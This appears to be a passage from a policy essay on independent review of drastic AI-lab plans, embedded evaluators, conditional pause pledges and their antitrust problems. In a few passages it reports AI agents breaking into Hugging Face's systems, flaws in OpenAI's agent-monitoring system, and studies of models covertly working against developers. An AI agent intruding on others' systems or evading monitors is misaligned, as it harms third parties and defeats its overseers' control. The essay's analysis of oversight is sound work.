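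His argument is reasonable, but it leaves the company to judge which facts are too dangerous to share. As a partial remedy, METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the missing material mattered to METR's conclusions. In its review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) had also assessed the redactions against four criteria. A plan against a rival would need even more secrecy, so its reviewers would need at least these rights.

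### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how time and scope can limit a review. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying how the agents had behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days and then invited them back twice.

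OpenAI also limited the investigators to a period it chose, which Greenblatt (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July in a summary of the investigation. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. However, they stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

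According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller inquiry would need the ability to run all the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. Reviewers of a drastic plan would need much of this if the plan relied on AI to carry it out, as most proposed pivotal acts do. They would also need information about the plan's target, and the proposer may have little that is reliable.

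### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a laboratory with access close to an employee's. The essay also called for laboratories to coordinate on the pace of AI development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei says the evaluators should verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to admit embedded evaluators.

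Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Then on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees.

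These terms apply only to the highest of three levels. METR was the only evaluator at that level when UA.News published *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can still publish without approval. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

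OpenAI had run a small trial before making its promise. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. They found several new weaknesses and wrote a 61-page report for the company. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI redacted. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the repairs.

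In late September OpenAI published the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, which include giving a company time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). On 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes terms much narrower than Altman's promise:

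| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a broader study of monitoring still under negotiation |
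| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

None of these projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,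 and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may bear a grudge, but the published terms support much of what they say. In early December Zvi concluded that neither laboratory had delivered the full employee-like access it had promised. Anthropic has come closer. Both companies have so far let outsiders examine their models and safety practices, but neither has announced that evaluators will see its plans for dealing with competitors.

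### The White House accord and Illinois

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI now presents its four assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. But the oversight is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders investigate and publish.

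An auditor who checks safety controls might never hear about a plan to disable a rival, so the board committee could require the company to send any such plan to outsiders before spending money on preparations. This would be a modest change to the company's rules, and directors have good reason to want it, since they could face lawsuits over an attack they did not know about.

State legislation such as Illinois SB 315 could give outside audits the legal force that the accord lacks. Whether those audits would catch a drastic plan depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its published safety framework will find such a plan only if the framework covers action against others. Proposed federal powers to block training would go further, but they also concern what a developer builds, and a developer could attack a competitor using its existing models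 if they were good enough.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

Karpf doubts that voluntary review can work at all. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but Karpf says banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He argues that evaluators who earn far less than the engineers they work beside will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and that if the laboratory matches those salaries, the evaluators will depend on its money.

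Accenture is easy to criticise on these grounds because Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Goodfire's position is also awkward, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which counts in its favour, but a reviewer who might receive such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

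METR is harder to dismiss. It relies on donations and says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though laboratories give it access and free use of their models. Karpf cites critics who say it is still not independent, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. They are right about the authority, but while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR published its finding that the company had understated the pace of its research. A captured reviewer would not be expected to do that.

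Assumptions that reviewers share with the planners are a more serious problem for plan review than money. AI safety is a small field, and many evaluators have worked with the people they evaluate. A reviewer who believes that superintelligence is near and that most laboratories are reckless will easily accept that somebody must act. That reviewer may be honest, unpaid and very good at finding flaws in a model, and still provide little more protection than the case in the third row of the table, where the risk was 38%.

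A proposer should therefore not choose the whole panel. Several laboratories and foundations could pay into a common fund, and an administrator could draw the reviewers by lot from a list agreed in advance. At least one member should think that the danger from AI is exaggerated, and others should know about diplomacy, criminal law or the target's country. Members should not hold shares in the proposer or its rivals, or join any of these companies for a fixed period after the review. OpenAI's protocol in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

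Some sceptics and diplomats will not understand the evidence, and a panel made up only of outsiders could miss an obvious technical error. But a proposer who can't explain to an intelligent diplomat why war is unlikely has not yet made that part of the case.

### Time, leaks and the law

One security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." The specialist expects them to spend most of their time trying to keep up with internal documents, and warns that whatever they miss may be what matters. This is a fair criticism of using six people to supervise a whole company. Reviewing one plan is a smaller job, but the reviewers still need to be able to demand documents the proposer did not think to include.

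An emergency leaves less time for review. The American board took several months to review the flu papers, and a laboratory that believes its rival will finish a dangerous system next week won't wait that long. If the reviewers have already judged the general plan and the conditions for using it, they only need to check whether those conditions hold. If there is no time even for that, the rules should count the lack of an answer as a refusal. This could lead to everyone's death, as supporters of pivotal acts will point out, but treating silence as permission would give every proposer a reason to wait until the last minute to ask.

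Companies also fear that evaluators will pass secrets to competitors. OpenAI's trial dealt with this by having staff accompany the researchers and keeping their computers on the premises. These precautions work for source code but less well for a plan, which a reviewer can remember and pass on in one sentence. A leak would warn the plan's target. The need for secrecy therefore makes even an honest review harder, and a small panel seems better than a large one.

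Outside review also raises a legal problem that better security would not solve. If a laboratory plans to break into a competitor's computers, a private panel's approval would not make the attack legal. Reviewers who help improve the plan might become accomplices, and conscientious ones might report it to the police. A laboratory whose plan involves a crime has to take it to a government with the authority to act, or give it up. Private review is more suitable when a laboratory is considering a drastic but lawful step, such as publishing a dangerous finding, releasing a model's weights or destroying its own most advanced system.

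### Whether reviewers can stop the plan

The embedded evaluators' published terms do not appear to let any of them halt a laboratory's work. Their influence comes from what they can tell the public. This may be enough for a model, because a company can still withdraw the model after a critical report, but a warning published after an irreversible attack comes too late to help the victims.

Giving one panel a veto has a drawback, as the last row of the table shows. As a compromise, the panel could delay a plan for a fixed period and require the proposer to answer its objections in writing. If the proposer still wants to go ahead, a second panel that has not spoken to the first could decide. For a step that nobody can undo, both panels should have to approve. If errors are independent, this would reduce the chance that one actor's harmful plan goes ahead to about 0.4%, but a good plan would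 pass its proposer's own judgment and both panels only 60% of the time. Someone who thinks inaction is the greater danger will find this too strict.

### Who could exploit a review

A proposer can quietly consult reviewers until one approves the plan. This recreates the unilateralist's curse with reviewers in place of actors, because a proposer who consults five reviewers needs only one to approve by mistake. To prevent this, the proposer could deposit a dated copy of the plan with the administrator before approaching anyone, and each reviewer could receive the names and opinions of earlier reviewers.

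Proposers can also ask reviewers too narrow a question. A reviewer might confirm that a tool for disabling computers works as described, and the laboratory might then tell its board that outside experts have approved the operation. OpenAI's agreements show how easily a company can divide a large subject into narrow assignments. Reviewers should therefore state in every approval what they did not examine, and they should be free to correct anyone who misuses their names.

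A company can also mislead reviewers by showing them one plan while preparing another. Zvi accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping a different one for actual use, and worries that any company could game a formal risk report in a similar way. This is harder to do when reviewers can read working documents and talk to ordinary employees, so restrictions on interviews matter a great deal. Even a genuine approval can do harm if managers use it to deflect blame and stop looking for problems themselves.

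Reviewers may abuse their position too. A panel with a veto could demand jobs, funding or a favourable policy in return for its consent. Perhaps more often, it would refuse everything, because people blame reviewers when a plan they approved causes a disaster, but seldom notice when a plan they refused would have prevented one. Written reasons, fixed terms and a right of appeal would limit both kinds of abuse. Whoever hears the appeal should not be able to dismiss reviewers just for refusing a plan.

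An evaluator that works for several laboratories has a conflict of interest. METR has staff inside Anthropic and is assessing OpenAI's largest training run. If either company asked it to review a plan against the other, METR might know from its confidential work that the plan rested on a mistake, but be unable to say so. It would also find it hard to keep working with the target while keeping the plan secret. An organisation in that position should decline the review. Because only a few groups can evaluate the most advanced models, a panel may then have to do without the people who know most about the target.

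## Committing in advance to act with other laboratories

The usual argument for disabling a rival's project is that the rival won't stop by itself. If laboratories could trust one another to stop when a model proved dangerous, they would have much less reason to consider force. Conditional commitments, in which each laboratory promises to pause only if named others do too, are meant to create that trust.

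### Five laboratories and a pause

Suppose five laboratories are each deciding whether to pause their most advanced work. Each pause makes the world safer, which is worth 1 to every laboratory, but the laboratory that pauses loses 2 in business. A laboratory that pauses alone ends up with −1. If all five pause, each gets 3. If four pause, they get 2 each, while the fifth gets 4 because it benefits from the extra safety without losing business.

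A laboratory does better by 1 if it continues, whatever the others do, because it saves 2 and gives up only 1. All five therefore continue and get nothing. They may all know that a joint pause would be better, but that doesn't make it worthwhile for any of them to pause first.

A pledge that binds only if all five laboratories sign removes this problem. A laboratory that signs loses nothing if another refuses, and once four have signed, the fifth gets 3 by signing and 0 by refusing. But any one laboratory can block the pledge by refusing. If each has the earlier 16% chance of misjudging the pause as harmful, the pledge fails 58% of the time.

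If the pledge binds once four laboratories have signed, a single doubter can't stop it, and it takes effect 82% of the time. But this brings back free riding, because a laboratory that expects the other four to sign would rather stay out and get a payoff of 4. All five can reason this way, so in equilibrium each signs with probability 8/9, and about 10% of the time fewer than four sign and the pledge doesn't take effect.

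The table shows the average payoff per laboratory, assuming that the pause really is worthwhile.

| Pledge binds if | Laboratories free ride where they can | Each has a 16% chance of honestly refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All five sign | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| At least four sign | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Requiring unanimity works better against selfishness, but a four-of-five threshold works better against honest disagreement, and informed people disagree a great deal about whether pausing AI would help. Four of five therefore seems the better rule, provided the pause still works without the fifth laboratory. If the fifth uses the time to overtake the others and each of them loses more than 2 as a result, the four would have been better off not pausing.

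The four could also make staying out less attractive by withholding something worth more than 1. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several things that laboratories could share, including safety methods, accident reports and computing power for safety tests. Computing power is the better thing to withhold, because keeping safety methods from the least cautious laboratory could increase the danger.

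### Why the promise has to come early

If laboratories wait until a crisis to consult each other, they will already know which of them has the most to lose. Suppose a joint pause would benefit each of five laboratories by 5, but the leader would lose 6 by pausing and the others would lose 1 each. The average loss is 2, so before they know who will lead, each can expect a net gain of 3 and has reason to commit to the pause. Once the leader knows its position, it expects a net loss of 1 and will refuse. A crisis also leaves little time to settle what counts as pausing or who may inspect whose computers.

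The leader will still be tempted to break a promise it made early, because it would get 4 instead of −1 by carrying on while the other four pause. The penalty for a breach therefore has to be greater than 5. The promise also needs a trigger clear enough that the leader can't deny it has been met, and the others need a way to check that the leader has stopped.

The less likely cheating is to be detected, the larger the penalty must be. If all five laboratories have the same costs again, one that secretly continues gains 1. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, only a penalty greater than 4 will deter it. The others can also threaten to end the pause. If the payoffs are monthly, the cheater would then lose 3 for every remaining month, so with six months to go, a 6% chance of detection in the current month is enough to deter it. In the last month, the cheater has no later months of the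 pause to lose, so a pause with a fixed end date needs some other penalty, such as a deposit that the cheater forfeits. Ending the pause is a poor punishment anyway, since it hurts the honest signatories and brings back the danger.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

The best-known promise of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

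This promise directly addresses the fear behind a pivotal act, that a second team will rush to catch up with a careful first one. OpenAI would also have to give up a lot to keep it, so it is more interesting than a general statement about safety. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and shares its values, and nobody is responsible for checking that decision. OpenAI also has a strong commercial reason to conclude that no rival qualifies. A laboratory deciding whether to sabotage OpenAI therefore couldn't safely assume that OpenAI would help it.

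Felstead still quoted the clause as OpenAI's position in November 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have invoked it for anyone. OpenAI's more recent statements fit the clause badly. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said on 30 November 2026 that it supports a competitive ecosystem, not a race with a single winner. OpenAI would make a single winner more likely if it stopped competing and joined the leading project.

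The clause could work better if it named the people who decide whether a project qualifies and if several laboratories adopted it. Even then, it would work only if the laboratories agreed on which of them was ahead. If two laboratories each considered itself the safe leader, each would wait for the other to help.

### Coordinated pausing

A more detailed scheme dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose tying pauses to tests for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons. The scheme has five steps:

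1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

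During a pause, developers would not only stop training but also restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research. They could not release the weights of their most advanced models, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Alaga and Schuett also point out that developers can prepare for a pause by finding other uses for the idle computers and not promising release dates. A laboratory that has prepared loses less by pausing, so it is more likely to pause as promised.

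The main advantage of this scheme over earlier calls to pause is its specific trigger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Experts support conditional pauses, at least in principle. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. Scrutiny between laboratories got little support, which is a problem for a scheme that depends on knowing what competitors have found.

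Alaga and Schuett don't say how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, or how similar another model must be for its developer to stop as well. The first question is hard because one failed test can stop everybody. If each of five laboratories has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm per round of testing, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The whole group acts on the most alarming test, just as it follows its most pessimistic member when everyone has a veto. Requiring a second evaluator to repeat the test before the other laboratories stop would reduce these errors, though the developer of the model that failed should stop at once.

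A laboratory that has fallen behind could also exploit the trigger by reporting a frightening result to halt its competitors, especially if its own next model is months away. An independent evaluator should therefore confirm the result before any other laboratory has to pause. Laboratories are probably more tempted to avoid a pause by not looking for dangerous abilities. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting employees who report missing tests and giving an outside body the right to read documents and interview staff.

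The proposed scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or all hire the same auditor, who would tell every developer when any model failed its tests. In the fourth, the law would require developers to run the tests and pause.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, which was a stronger promise than any of them had made. It removed the promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

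The five-laboratory example would predict this. A laboratory that pauses alone gets −1, and a promise to do so becomes harder to keep as competition intensifies. But if the policy requires a pause only when a laboratory has a lead, two level laboratories with the same policy will not pause, even if both have dangerous models. The policy is therefore least likely to produce a pause in a close race, when the pressure on safety is greatest.

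In June 2026 Anthropic made a different conditional statement, saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. It said a credible pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree beforehand on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

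These requirements are sensible, but a company that says it "expects" to pause hasn't quite promised to. The condition is also hard to meet. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls its own comment from June that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge, because at least one rival would never pause. Whether this is fair depends on how many rivals must pause, and Anthropic didn't give a number. If it meant every developer near the frontier, including those in China, the pledge resembles the unanimous version in the example, and Anthropic gave up little by making it. The pledge would have been far more useful if it had named the companies whose agreement would be enough.

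### From the July letter to the November delay

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading laboratories signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not call for a slowdown at that time.

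Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. By one count, the signatories included only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, though senior people signed at a higher rate. Zvi noticed that Elon Musk's company, SpaceXAI, was conspicuously missing. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter played down the danger. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the laboratories want the option of a joint slowdown and don't think their employers can create it alone.

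Six weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that laboratories must improve their models more slowly. His two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it, which is close to the third step of coordinated pausing.

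He proposed three measures. The first was embedded evaluators, the only measure Anthropic adopted without waiting for others. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

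Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, all publicly supported him the same day, even though they were competitors. But they did not settle how much to slow down, when to start or how to check that the others had done so. If one of their companies had continued at full speed on 13 September, it would not have broken any agreed term.

On 22 November OpenAI made a more specific proposal. Pachocki suggested "common limits" on training, which developers would promise not to cross until people had better ways to monitor what AI systems do. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that, on a logarithmic scale, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's test,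 and that OpenAI expects important new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Neither OpenAI's post nor the press report that The Vanguard USA consulted mentions any other developer agreeing.

A numerical limit is a much clearer trigger than "dangerous", but laboratories don't measure perplexity in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces, called tokens, which makes each piece easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total error of 100. A model that divides the text into 125 tokens scores 0.80 per token, while one that divides it into 150 scores 0.67 and appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Measuring the error per character on a text that all the laboratories share would remove this difference, though each laboratory would have to show that it had not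 trained on the text. OpenAI's figures currently come from its own private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

Both companies made announcements on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He described six weeks as very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

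According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, while dozens of engineers have moved from improving models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than a hundred other employees are following. Anthropic also said it would extend the delay if its safeguards weren't ready by January. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use the model for research on making AI more capable.

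Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can check that anything moved. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Both criticisms are correct, though the author believes the delay was real because Anthropic disclosed it to investors in October, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. A laboratory can make its restraint more believable by putting its safety promises in a prospectus, because regulators and shareholders already punish companies for lying in one.

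OpenAI's announcement, *People must remain in control of the future*, dealt mostly with principles. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limits as safety methods improved. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it and lose human control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same. They also complained that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

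A conditional commitment could remove that uncertainty, but OpenAI did not offer terms for one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed that limit.

The table separates promises and solitary actions from agreements.

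| Event | Promised | Done alone | Agreed with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | To assist a safe project that is close to AGI | Nothing known | Nothing |
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | An expectation of pausing if others verifiably do | Nothing | Nothing |
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | Nothing | A joint request to the government |
| Amodei's essay and the replies, September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Both later admitted evaluators on limited terms | General support for pacing, without terms |
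| OpenAI's pause, September | To resume only with better safeguards | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | Nothing |
| Anthropic's delay, November | To extend it if safeguards aren't ready | Postponed pretraining by at least six weeks | Nothing |
| OpenAI's statement, November | Not to build superintelligence at the cost of human control | Published its perplexity figures | Nothing |

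The closest thing to a joint commitment is the voluntary White House accord. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, according to Altman, the companies agreed in the accord to establish standards and best practices for safety. The accord does not commit anyone to a joint pause.

The two companies' solitary pauses show that the five-laboratory example is too pessimistic about short pauses. A short pause can benefit the laboratory that makes it, for instance by preventing the theft of a valuable model, and the laboratory can then pause without a promise from anyone. But these pauses don't show that either company would stop for a year while a rival continued.

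### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American law might forbid laboratories from signing a joint pledge. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means illegal regardless of any justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example, and a joint pause could count as one because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

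Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how a coordinated pause binds its members.

| Version | What binds a laboratory | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Joint agreement | A promise to competitors | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with the auditor | Lower, but one laboratory's failure still restricts another's output |
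| Legal duty | A statute | Very little |

Features such as notification, inspection and penalties make a pledge credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Laboratories therefore have a legal incentive to make vague promises, which are the least useful for preventing drastic action.

Laboratories could argue that their agreement protects the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, claiming that it would lead to dangerous work, and the Court saw this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI laboratories, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. But a laboratory's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general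 who need not follow a lenient federal policy.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the essay and the supportive replies created an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions to services such as ChatGPT and Claude less valuable. The subscribers cite the July letter as evidence that the coordination began earlier, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

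The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. They complain that competitors instead agreed privately to restrain themselves.

The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, and the public replies are weak evidence of one. Four executives said that slowing down was a good idea, but did not say what any of them would do. Harm will also be difficult to prove. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models in November. But competitors can make an illegal agreement without a signed contract, and the plaintiffs may find more specific messages in the companies' private files.

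The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether one would be illegal.

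Amodei had foreseen the problem in September, when he suggested that the government could issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" without taking part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. They may both be right, because a company can publish its test results or admit inspectors without making an agreement with a competitor. But a waiver that covers only conversations would not clearly protect a promise to stop training, which is the commitment most likely to be illegal.

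Guidance from the government would be easier to obtain than a new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, and have since opened a public inquiry into new guidance. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when courts should judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. This would reassure the laboratories, but it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. A law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of danger would solve the problem more completely, because developers who stopped to obey it would not be conspiring.

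Congress may be reluctant to grant an exemption. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies, because they could use it to collude. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. That description is too strong if it means the legal problem is imaginary, since the companies are being sued over their public statements. But the critics are right that a general exemption would be dangerous, and Felstead agrees that the companies should not get one.

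A narrow exemption could cover only written agreements that the companies publish and file with the government. It could require a safety test as the trigger, ban any discussion of prices or customers, and expire after a year. If companies refused these terms, the critics' suspicion would be more plausible.

### Who could exploit a joint pause

The incumbents could use a pause to act as a cartel. Training new models is expensive, and companies that all stop at once can save money, keep their prices up and go on selling their existing models. In the example, a laboratory that profited from pausing would sign even if it thought the pause had no safety benefit. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape rules in its own favor. One way to test signatories' motives is to make the pause unprofitable, for instance by requiring them to spend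 their savings on safety research. The agreement should also leave them free to cut prices and let new companies join on the same terms.

A laboratory that is behind could exploit a pause differently, by catching up while keeping its promise. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown might let the least cautious developers catch up. This is especially likely with a fixed ceiling on capability. If the leader reaches the ceiling six months before a rival and has to wait there for nine, the rival catches up and waits only three months. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a long wait at the ceiling could eliminate that lead as well.

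The parties could prevent this by freezing every laboratory where it is, but that would protect the leader's position, as a cartel would, so neither design is neutral. A ceiling is easier to defend if the danger comes mainly from the most capable model, while a general freeze makes more sense if the laboratories that are behind are the careless ones. The parties should choose before they know who will be ahead, for the same reason they should make the promise early.

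Other signatories may continue in secret or follow the agreement's wording but not its purpose. A limit on perplexity covers pretraining, but laboratories also improve models afterwards, for example by training them to reason step by step. Zvi observes that OpenAI's perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models' abilities improved greatly. A laboratory could therefore stay within such a limit for years while building much more dangerous systems. An agreement also has to cover later training and the use of AI in research. Inspectors need records of how a laboratory uses its computers, not just a list of its large training runs.

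A suspected breach could also give someone an excuse for the drastic step the pledge was supposed to prevent. A laboratory that has paused for months and believes a rival has cheated may feel entitled to break into the rival's systems. If each signatory judges breaches for itself, the most suspicious one will decide for all of them. The agreement should name an independent body to decide whether a breach has occurred and list the permitted responses, such as resuming work, claiming the deposit or informing a government. It should explicitly rule out sabotage, even against a laboratory that has broken its word.

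## Committing in advance to let governments decide

A laboratory that has ruled out sabotaging its rivals may still discover that one of them is about to build something dangerous. It could promise in advance to take such discoveries to a government and accept the government's decision. A government can order inspections, seize equipment and negotiate with other states, while a company can't lawfully stop a rival by force. But officials can also be wrong, and some may want the power for themselves.

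### What a laboratory would promise

The laboratory would promise to tell named officials about any dangerous ability in its own models and any serious threat it discovers elsewhere. It would then wait for a lawful decision and would not act against others itself. No laboratory appears to have promised all of this.

The promise has to name the officials, because otherwise a laboratory could tell one friendly adviser and claim to have kept its word. Listing several offices would be safer, such as a security agency and the senior members of both parties on a congressional committee. The promise also needs a deadline for the government's reply. While it waits, the laboratory could pause its own work or improve its security, since neither is aimed at anyone else.

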